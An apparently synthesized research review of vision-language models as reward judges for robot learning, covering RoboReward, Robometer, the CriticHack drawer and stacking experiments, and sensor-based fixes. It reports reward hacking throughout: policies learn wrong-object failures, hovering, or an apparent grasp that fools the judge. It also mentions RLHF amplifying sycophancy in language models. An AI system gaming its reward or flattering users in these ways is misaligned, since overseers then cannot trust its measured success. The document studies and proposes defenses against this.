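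Preferring missed successes only works if the judge accepts some successes. Qwen3-VL-8B's original instructions for the stick task led it to reject every clip, and a policy learns nothing from a reward that is always zero. The same would happen if a robot had to put a toy at the back of a drawer and the judge rejected every attempt because no camera could see inside. This is especially a problem early in training, when successes are already rare.

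### Does a more accurate judge train a better robot?

*RoboReward* tests this in simulation and on a real robot. In simulation, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to score robot attempts from 1 to 5 and saved versions at different stages of training. They measured each version's average error on unseen attempts, then used its scores as rewards to train policies on three tasks. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

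The policy also learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. When the success labels were correct, however, they worked about as well as the predicted progress scores. The slower learning therefore came from errors in the model's success predictions, not from the use of a two-valued reward.

For the real-robot test, the researchers compared human rewards with two judges from their benchmark of 22 models. These are the average errors of six of the models on the five-point scale, for the whole benchmark and for policy trials from several laboratories:

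| Judge | Whole benchmark | Policy trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The rankings differ because most of the benchmark is successful recordings and failures made from them, while the policy trials include natural failures. Accuracy also varies widely between collections. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one and 1.37 on another, and even RoboReward-8B's was 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot.

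The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that neither judge had seen in training. They used the same training method and the same number of steps with each source of rewards, and tested every policy in 20 trials:

| Source of rewards | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

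After training on rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the policy put the monkey on the towel only once more in 20 trials than before. That model gave full marks when the gripper still held the toy above the towel, so letting go may have earned the policy little extra reward, though the researchers don't establish this as the cause. The drawer policy improved considerably despite the model's errors. The gap between RoboReward-8B and human rewards is less certain, because with 20 trials per policy, a difference of five successes on the monkey task could be chance.

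A later study found a much weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) trained the policy π0 on a real robot with five versions of Robometer-4B, a VLM-based reward model. One was the original, and the other four had extra training on recorded failures. Training with each version on three tasks gave 15 pairs of a reward model and a trained policy. Across these pairs, the policy's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked attempts and 0.24 with how well it separated successes from failures.

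With only 15 pairs, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong. The two studies also differ in the range of models they compared. *RoboReward* compared versions of one model from different stages of its training, including one with no training on the tasks, so their accuracy probably varied widely. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared mostly reward models that were reasonably good. They conclude that a test on recordings can catch a broken reward model but doesn't reliably rank good ones.

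On a cup-stacking task, π0 succeeded in 45% of trials before training and 5% after training with rewards from the original Robometer. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer reported about 50% progress before the robot had moved anything. A policy could perhaps collect this reward just by leaving the cups alone. The success rate fell even though training also used correct human labels for whether each attempt had succeeded. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training with Robometer's rewards can also increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

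A judge that does well on one set of recordings may also fail on another. When Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward-8B in their own simulated tasks, the policies almost never succeeded. Changing how they converted its scores into rewards did not help. They suspect that the model did not transfer to simulated images because it had learned from real recordings.

None of these robot experiments used a judge as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may well provide better rewards, but their higher accuracy on recordings doesn't show how accurately they would judge a policy that is learning from their mistaken rewards.

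### Preference labels with the same errors

If a judge overrates every attempt by the same amount, comparing attempts instead of scoring them avoids the error, because only their order matters. A blind spot can still cause the judge to rank attempts in the wrong order or to rate two very different outcomes as equally good.

Suppose a judge prefers a real placement to an ordinary failure in 90% of comparisons. The usual formula for fitting a reward model then separates their scores by

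ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2

If the judge made random errors in 30% of comparisons, the difference would shrink to about 0.85, but the real placement would still score higher.

Now suppose the judge also prefers hovering to an ordinary failure 90% of the time, and can't tell hovering from a real placement. If an ordinary failure scores 0, hovering and placement both score 2.2. A policy that places the cup half the time averages 1.1, and one that hovers 95% of the time averages about 2.1. Training again favors hovering, even though the judge rates it no higher than a real placement on average. More comparisons would only make the reward model's estimate that the two are equal more precise.

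In 2017, a simulated hand trained on human preferences learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it. A VLM that mistakes an apparent grasp for a real one could teach a robot the same behavior.

Methods for cleaning noisy labels may not solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of preference-based learning in which the labeling errors depended on features of the attempts. In some settings, a leading method designed to withstand noisy labels did much worse under these errors, and a method without explicit noise correction often did better.

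The choice of pairs can also make the error harder to correct. *RL-VLM-F* takes the images that the judge compares from the policy's own training. If a policy in such a system starts to hover more often, more new pairs will show hovering in both images, and fewer will include a real placement that could reveal the difference.

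## Can a robot's success rate rise while it learns the wrong behavior?

A robot's success rate can rise while it learns the wrong behavior. *CriticHack*, a study from October 2026, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a model called Robometer. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Someone who measured only the success rate would have missed this problem, unlike in the nut-assembly task of Gumbsch and colleagues, where true success stayed at zero.

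Opening the upper drawer is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

### Robometer and the errors of RoboReward

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-VL-4B as a reward model on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For each frame, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to be complete. Failed attempts seldom come with progress labels, so the researchers also trained the model to compare pairs of recordings. Some pairs showed a success and a failure at the same task. Others showed two different tasks, and the model had to pick the one that matched the instruction. In a third group, one recording ran partly backward, as if the robot were undoing its work.

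Robometer is now part of LeRobot, a software library for robot learning. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* notes that Robometer uses only video and language, not contact forces or object positions.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward-4B, the smaller version of RoboReward, by using each to train a real robot arm on two tasks. One was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The other was to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The policy, π0, started with a success rate of 20% on both tasks.

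| Measure | RoboReward-4B | Robometer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success with the bowl after training | 55% | 85% |
| Correct success verdicts during bowl training | 6 | 18 |
| False successes during bowl training | 45 | 0 |
| Success with the corn and lid after training | 20% | 70% |

The reward model RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot moved something other than the bowl. Of its 51 success verdicts, 45 were wrong, yet the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55%.

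The reward model RoboReward often gave full marks when a real robot dropped the corn near the pot. The system then moved on to the lid as if the first step were complete. After training, the robot often repeated the near-miss, dropping the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

The researchers tested each policy in only 20 trials, but *TrustRoboReward* (2026) also reports errors by RoboReward. In one example, an attempt deserved the lowest score, 1 out of 5, but RoboReward-4B gave it a 4, and RoboReward-8B and two untrained Qwen3-VL models gave it a 5. The paper attributes such errors to reliance on coarse cues about the object or the action.

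Robometer produced no false successes with the bowl. *CriticHack* also tests it where the right and wrong objects are harder to tell apart.

### The drawer experiment

An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimeters further. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, and the reward model never received them.

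The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations, and it made 5,040 attempts in each training run. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open, up to the required 54 millimeters.

The researchers tested every trained policy from the same 512 random seeds. The starting policy had a success rate of 17.2% and a wrong-object rate of 14.1%. These are the changes in percentage points:

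| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. The 1.6-point increase with the completion signal is within the margin of error, but the 9.2-point difference between the two rewards is outside it. Three further runs with each reward gave a similar result.

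Training with Robometer made the policy better at opening drawers but not at choosing the right one. The policy began with about 1.2 successes for every wrong-object failure and ended with 1.1. After training on the completion signal, it had about two successes for every wrong-object failure.

The published recipe rewards progress and ends an attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

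The wrong-object rate also leaves out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because these count as successes. The share of all attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer further rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and by 5.0 points with the completion signal.

The researchers compared attempts from the same seeds before and after training to see what the new wrong-object failures had replaced. They used a second starting policy, which had already trained on rewards from RoboReward and Robometer. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. The policy had mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened one drawer or the other.

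The researchers then tested the first starting policy and the policies trained from it on a real Franka arm, without further training, in front of a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. They ran 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The measured gap between the two wrong-object rates was 14.2 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points. Robometer's gain in success could be due to chance.

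### Why Robometer's accuracy hid the problem

Researchers commonly test whether a reward model gives successes higher scores than failures. They often measure this with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

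The starting policy's 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but 0.539 for separating successes from wrong-object failures, which is barely better than guessing.

Both numbers can be true because the AUROC is an average over all pairs of a success and a failure. It therefore splits exactly into one part for each kind of failure:

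AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other)

Here λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, 72/424 or about 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The other failures account for most of the average, and most of them are easy to recognize because the robot made little progress. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.83 × 0.914, or about 0.76.

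With the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer usually scored wrong-drawer failures higher than successes. Its AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, but its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

To trace the error, the researchers rescored the same images with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average score fell below 0.02 for attempts that had opened either drawer. When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while the wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer, averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same error.

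This qualifies the account in FailBench that judges do well when the outcome depends on which object moved. Color distinguishes a red cup from a blue one, but the middle and upper drawers differ mainly in position, so telling the drawers apart is a spatial judgment.

Robometer's training may also have left this gap. When Liang and colleagues showed Robometer pairs of recordings of different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. But different tasks often involve different movements or objects, so a model can learn to tell them apart without learning what "middle" refers to. *CriticHack* recommends adding training examples that show the same action on another object in the same scene.

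### Which outcomes become more frequent?

Robometer gave wrong-object failures a slightly lower average score than successes, 0.61 compared with 0.64. To see why training still increased them, suppose that it maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's attempts have shifted from those of the starting policy. The constant β sets the penalty for this shift, so a large β means weak optimization.

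Let p₀ be the probability of a particular attempt before training, p its probability afterward, and r its reward. At the optimum, nothing can be gained by shifting a little probability from one attempt to another. This requires r − β ln(p/p₀) to have the same value for every attempt, and solving for p gives

p ∝ p₀ × exp(r/β)

Adding up all attempts with the same outcome gives

p(outcome) ∝ p₀(outcome) × E[exp(r/β)]

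where E is the average over the starting policy's attempts with that outcome. When β is large, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. Dividing by the same average over all attempts then gives

p(outcome) ≈ p₀(outcome) × [1 + (mean reward of outcome − mean reward of all attempts)/β]

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean reward is above the mean for all attempts, even if it scores no higher than success.

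The drawer results illustrate this. As a simplification, suppose that every attempt with the same outcome gets the same reward, and set β to 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(r/0.5) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

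The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 2.08. The mean reward of all attempts is 0.32, far below the reward for opening either drawer. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both become a larger share of attempts, while the other failures become a smaller share.

Rewards vary within each outcome, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the actual scores of the 512 attempts. They chose β so that the average reward rose by as much as it had in training. The rule predicted increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For a different reward, from a small classifier trained on simulator labels, the rule predicted that success would rise by 33.3 points, but it rose by 15.9. The rule thus predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It only changes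 how often existing behaviors occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

As optimization gets stronger, the highest scores matter more than the averages, because exp(r/β) grows so quickly. Of the 16 attempts by the second starting policy and its successors that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures. The researchers also ran a simpler kind of training that left the policy unchanged and only selected among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise from which the policy generates movements. In one such run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Optimizing the same reward model can therefore raise the success rate in one experiment and lower it in another.

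*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the initial share of agreeing answers, so a behavior that starts out very rare grows slowly.

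### Predictions for a stacking task

The researchers applied the rule to the main drawer result only after training. Their stacking experiment is a stronger test because they made their predictions beforehand.

The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it chose a cube mostly by position, so a wrong stack usually took the place of a correct one. In this case, it is more relevant to compare the reward for wrong stacks with the reward for correct stacks than with the reward for all attempts.

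Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the lower of the two positions. With the red decoy there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted more wrong stacks. They predicted no increase in the other two layouts:

| Position of the correct cube | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Upper | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
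| Lower | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Upper | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held, with three training runs per layout. In the layouts where wrong stacks did not increase, success rose to 88% and 84%. When the researchers replaced Robometer's scores with the simulator's success signal in the first layout, wrong stacks disappeared there too, so the increase came from Robometer's scores and not from the layout alone.

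In the second layout, the rule's prediction depends on which attempts it compares. Wrong stacks averaged 0.52, above the mean of 0.34 for all attempts. If the rule had compared them with all attempts, it would have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared. Anyone applying the rule to a new task has to work out which behaviors the policy can substitute for one another.

The result in the third layout depends on how a policy generalizes. Robometer gave low scores to stacks with the blue decoy but scored wrong stacks with the red decoy higher than correct ones. Because the policy preferred the same position with both colors, the low scores for blue stacks also reduced wrong stacks with the red decoy.

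*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small network trained on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Under the reweighting rule, answers with equal rewards should keep their relative frequencies. But when the accepted wrong answer differed for every problem, wrong answers fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems penalized each one. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, their share rose to 16% on average, although one of the ten runs accounted for much of the rise. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference. A robot policy also shares its parameters across situations, so applying the rule to each situation separately can give wrong predictions.

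### A check to run before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so researchers can use it to test a reward model before they train on it. The *CriticHack* researchers propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object attempts have a higher mean reward than the attempts they compete with.

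The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, about a tenth or less of a single training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the recordings.

The researchers applied the check in nine studies, five with the drawer and four with stacking, and its prediction was correct every time. They had made seven of the nine predictions before training. These are the drawer results, with the last column showing how many more points wrong-object failures rose than with the simulator's signal:

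| Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for all attempts | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | +9.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | +9.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | +9.2 |
| Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | +5.3 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.0 |

The gap between the two means does not predict the size of the effect. Gaps of 0.07 and 0.29 each led to 9.2 extra points, partly because the rewards use different scales.

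Nine correct predictions are also less evidence than they may seem, because the studies used the same two simulated tasks and similar single-task policies. The rewards came from Robometer and RoboReward-8B, not from a large general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra. The check also flagged Robometer on videos of the real robot, where wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts. But the researchers trained only in simulation, so they did not test the effect of training a robot on such videos.

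Someone also has to decide which failures to label. A check for wrong-object failures would not detect that the robot is being rewarded for hovering with the cup above the plate, although the same comparison would work if a person labeled hovering separately. The check also tests the reward model only at the start of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of language models in which the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger.

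If the check rejects a reward model, shortening the training does not solve the problem. With the second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Stopping early would have reduced the harm but also lost most of the benefit.

### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

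The re-rendered reward in the last row of the table is the researchers' own fix. After each simulated attempt, they return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, render the eight frames again, and give them to the same Robometer model. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm in the same place but the drawer closed, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. The method needs no outcome labels and no change to the reward model.

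Re-rendering lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed almost unchanged at 0.61. Training policies on the new reward raised their success rate by 14.1 points and their wrong-object rate by 1.9 points, about the same as training with the simulator's completion signal. On the real arm, their wrong-object rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward. In the stacking layout where the rate of wrong stacks had risen to 69%, it fell to zero, and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

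Two further tests show that returning the objects to their places is what matters. When the researchers re-rendered the images without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks. When they gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimeter, drawer successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Nearly all of the starting policy's successes had nudged another drawer, so this rule also withheld reward from good attempts.

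Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore the position every object had during the attempt, so it can't be applied directly to a recording of a real robot. It could also cause errors in tasks where the robot has to move an unnamed object first, such as a box that blocks the drawer. Because it keeps the named object where the robot left it, it can't correct a reward for a failed grasp or a near-miss.

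## Which remedies close which gaps?

No tested remedy closes every gap. Training on manufactured failures helps a judge detect unfinished attempts and unmet instructions, but it has helped little with natural failures or unfamiliar robots. Extra sensors can detect contact that a camera misses, but researchers have mostly added them to models that control robots, rarely to judges.

### Unfinished attempts and unmet instructions

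Most robot recordings show successes, so anyone training a judge needs another source of failures. *RoboReward* uses two methods to create failure examples from successful videos.

One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A VLM describes the video in detail, and a language model proposes instructions that the robot's behavior would satisfy only partly or not at all. A VLM then rejects any proposal whose score doesn't fit the video. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, it earns partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because it did move the pepper, and no credit for an instruction to clean the pot.

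The other method keeps the instruction but cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point, before the robot finishes. Together, the two methods produced 54,135 examples.

To measure their effect, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter version of their model with and without these examples. The numbers are average errors on the five-point scale, so lower is better:

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Policy trials in several laboratories |
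|---|---:|---:|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL-4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful demonstrations and policy trials | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without manufactured failures made the model worse on the whole benchmark than no training. Every demonstration in that version had the top score, so the model presumably learned to give top scores to recordings of that kind. Adding both kinds of manufactured failure lowered the error from 1.450 to 0.845.

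But the benchmark includes failures made by the same two methods, so this gain partly measures how well the model recognizes such failures. On the policy trials, the manufactured examples made no real difference, while training on other natural attempts from the same source helped.

### Failed grasps and drops

Neither method can show a real slipped grasp. When only the instruction changes, the gripper in the video still grasps the pepper, carries it and releases it as intended. A shortened video ends while the gripper is still reaching for the pepper or carrying it. In a real slip, the fingers close and the arm completes its usual path, but the object stays behind. A judge that has learned to look for unfinished movement could easily accept such an attempt as a success.

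*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general problem, because reward models learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificial failures. It recommends training on real failures labeled by cause, such as a failed attempt, a drop or a wrong destination. VLMs notice drops far more often than wrong destinations, so a single "failure" label would make it hard to tell which of these a new judge had learned to detect. Training on real failures may still not be enough. VLAC-Cut, a judge trained on recordings with failures and recoveries, was the best single-camera specialist at detecting lost progress, but it missed most cases in which the robot undid something it had already achieved.

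Simulators can produce many physical failures. *DenseReward* (2026) simulates a gripper that misses the object, drops it after lifting it, or collides with something. The progress label rises until the mistake and then falls. *SOLE-R1* (2026) adds random deviations throughout a demonstration, so some attempts fail after a good grasp and end in a state that looks close to success.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues replayed successful demonstrations in simulation and disturbed one stage at a time. They used the simulator's record to label separately whether the robot had touched the object, grasped it securely, lifted it and placed it. They kept a failure only if two simulators agreed on these labels and the final state was stable, which guards against contact errors specific to one simulator.

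Video models can add failures to pictures of real scenes. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) generates videos in which the gripper closes too late, closes too weakly, opens by force or moves to the wrong position. The researchers chose these four failures because current video models could reproduce them reliably, so the training data leaves out failures that are harder to generate. *FailureGen* (2026) transfers motion from recordings of real failures into scenes from recordings of successes. Both approaches need the video model to depict contact accurately. A training video with an imagined grasp, like those in the experiments by Sudhakar and colleagues, would train a judge to make the mistake that the video was meant to correct.

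Some evidence suggests that varied failures help a policy. Zhao and colleagues collected 124,354 recordings of 85 tasks and trained a reward model to predict both whether the robot completed the task and what went wrong. On five tasks, policies trained with this reward did better than policies rewarded only for completion. The result doesn't separate slipped grasps from other failures.

### Specialist judges on unfamiliar robots

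Fine-tuning a judge on failures usually improves its scores on recordings like those it trained on. Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether the improvement carries over to other recordings by comparing the five specialists in FailBench with the models they were built from. Each pair received the same prompt, settings and input, and the scores are average balanced accuracy over thirteen collections:

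| Specialist | Original model | Specialist's score | Original model's score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five specialists scored below their original models, although the differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to matter. Guardian came close only because it scored higher on the two collections from its own developers. On the other eleven, it scored 0.596 and InternVL3-8B scored 0.639.

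RoboReward-8B had beaten its base model on its developers' benchmark. The two results are compatible, because a model's scores can be closer to the correct scores on average while it accepts more failures as successes.

RoboJev-27B, the judge that Chen released in October 2026, is a more successful specialist. Chen fine-tuned the language part of an existing open judge, JEV-27B-VL, on 52,598 recordings and left its vision encoder unchanged. The two models then judged the same images:

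| Recordings | Attempts | RoboJev-27B | JEV-27B-VL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SO-101 arm, all held-out attempts | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| SO-101 arm, two tasks left out of robot training | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Other laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% |

Fine-tuning produced a seven-point gain on the SO-101 arm, well outside the margin of error. But the training data included other sessions from the same setup, and on the two tasks left out of that data, the fine-tuned model judged only one more attempt correctly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did better on those two tasks with only four frames. Fine-tuning brought no improvement in other laboratories.

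At least it did little harm there, unlike the fine-tuning of some FailBench specialists. This may be because Chen penalized the model for moving away from JEV-27B-VL's answers on part of the training data. A version trained without this penalty ranked attempts from other laboratories less accurately (AUROC 0.847 instead of 0.890), though Chen trained each version only once.

RoboJev's predicted probabilities of success also tend to be too low in unfamiliar laboratories. A laboratory could label some of its own attempts and use them to choose a better threshold than 0.5. This would reduce missed successes, but it can't help when the model gives a failure a higher probability than real successes.

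Chen has not tested RoboJev as a reward. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled its training videos from the robotics community, so RoboJev may also have learned blind spots that those two models share.

### Hidden objects

A second camera can show what the first one misses, but it helps only if the judge uses the extra view correctly. Three views were not enough for FailBench's judges on the assembly recordings, and Gemma 4 31B misjudged the grapes even with three views.

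A wrist camera seems to help mainly where a small contact decides the outcome. *MVR* (2026) trains simulated robots partly on a VLM's scores for videos from several angles. Adding a wrist camera left the average success rate over ten tasks about the same, at 0.51 compared with 0.54 without it. Success rose clearly on pushing an object near a wall and on unplugging a peg, and fell slightly on some tasks that needed only large arm movements. The experiment measured the success of the trained policies rather than the accuracy of the VLM's scores, so it is only indirect evidence about judging.

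More frames can also capture an event that a later view hides. When RoboJev received only the final images from other laboratories, its AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.776. Even ten frames can miss a brief slip. If no camera recorded the object, the judge needs a "can't tell" option.

### Contact that the camera misses

Robots already record their joint angles and gripper opening. These readings, called proprioception, can reveal an empty grasp without a VLM. In *AGM* (2026), the system counts an object as picked up only if the gripper rises three centimeters while the arm still registers a load, or if tracked points in the camera image confirm the lift, so closing the gripper on air can't count as a success. The load check would still accept the wrong object if it weighed enough. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also cautions that gripper opening and motor current can suggest a grasp but can't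 confirm that it is stable.

Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *ProTracer*, gave such readings to a VLM judge. At every moment, their method notes whether each gripper is opening, closing or still, and whether each arm is moving. It then divides the recording into phases during which these signals change as little as possible. The cost of a phase from time s to time e is

C(s, e) = Σ_c min_v (number of moments t in the phase with x_c(t) ≠ v)

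where x_c(t) is the value of signal c at time t. The cost counts the moments that differ from each signal's most common value in that phase. A boundary usually falls where the gripper closes or the arm sets off, so the method takes its frames from there. Fixed rules also turn the readings into sentences about how the arm and gripper moved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the attempt from descriptions of the frames together with these sentences.

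The researchers compared this with simpler inputs on short recordings, which average 12 seconds, and on 100 long ones, which average 54 seconds:

| Judge and input | Correct verdicts, short | Correct verdicts, long | Correct failure type, long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video only | 95.8% | 67% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video and raw readings | 98.2% | 68% | 38.6% |
| ProTracer with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 87% | 57.9% |
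| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, video only | 95.4% | 88% | 37.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, video and raw readings | 96.7% | 83% | 40.4% |

On long recordings, raw numbers hardly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the full ProTracer method corrected a net 20 verdicts out of 100. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did just as well from video alone, so switching models can improve verdicts by the same amount. However, ProTracer was clearly better at identifying what had gone wrong.

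The high scores on the short recordings are weaker evidence of accurate verdicts than they appear. The published detection rates are consistent with a test set of 406 failures and 49 successes, on which a judge that always answered "failure" would score 89%. ProTracer scored 90.3% on these recordings without images and 98.2% without joint readings, so its verdicts depended mostly on vision.

The readings helped more with identifying when an attempt went wrong. With them, ProTracer located the start of the failure to within half a second in 71% of failed attempts, compared with 31% without them. In one recording, the gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the resulting spill became visible only at 16.4 seconds. Dong and colleagues don't report what share of each type of failure the judge detected, so the gain on failed grasps is unknown.

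Joint readings also help only when the failure changes how the arm moves. In Bedi's simulation, the classifier that used only joint speeds caught 97% of the false successes when one arm passed a cube to the other. It did much better than on peg insertion because a failed transfer changed the weight the arm carried. Adding force readings made no measurable difference. As with insertion, the percentage is optimistic because the simulated sensors had no noise.

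Force and touch sensors measure contact more directly than cameras do. *Contact Harness* (2026) describes how the different signals complement one another. Cameras show alignment and insertion depth. A wrist force sensor measures how hard and in which direction something pushes, but not where the contact is. Touch sensors on the fingers show how a held part is being bent, and a gap between the arm's intended and actual position suggests that something is blocking it. A peg stuck at the mouth of its hole might therefore be easier to identify from force and position together than from an image.

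Experiments with models that control robots suggest that touch, force and joint readings are useful. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with camera images, 16% with touch alone and 30% with both. In *ForceHarness* (2026), a general-purpose model without force readings succeeded in only 2 of 40 attempts at four contact tasks. It also failed every attempt to sort bottles by weight, which images can't show. In *META-Robot* (2026), joint and gripper signals raised success at picking up a thin sheet from 50% to 78%. The robot used them to tell whether it had touched the sheet or the table.

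Touch can be more informative than another camera. Results in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) imply success rates on one task of about 22% with neither a wrist camera nor touch sensors, 50% with only the camera, 82% with only touch sensors, and 72% with both. Adding sensors therefore doesn't always improve a policy.

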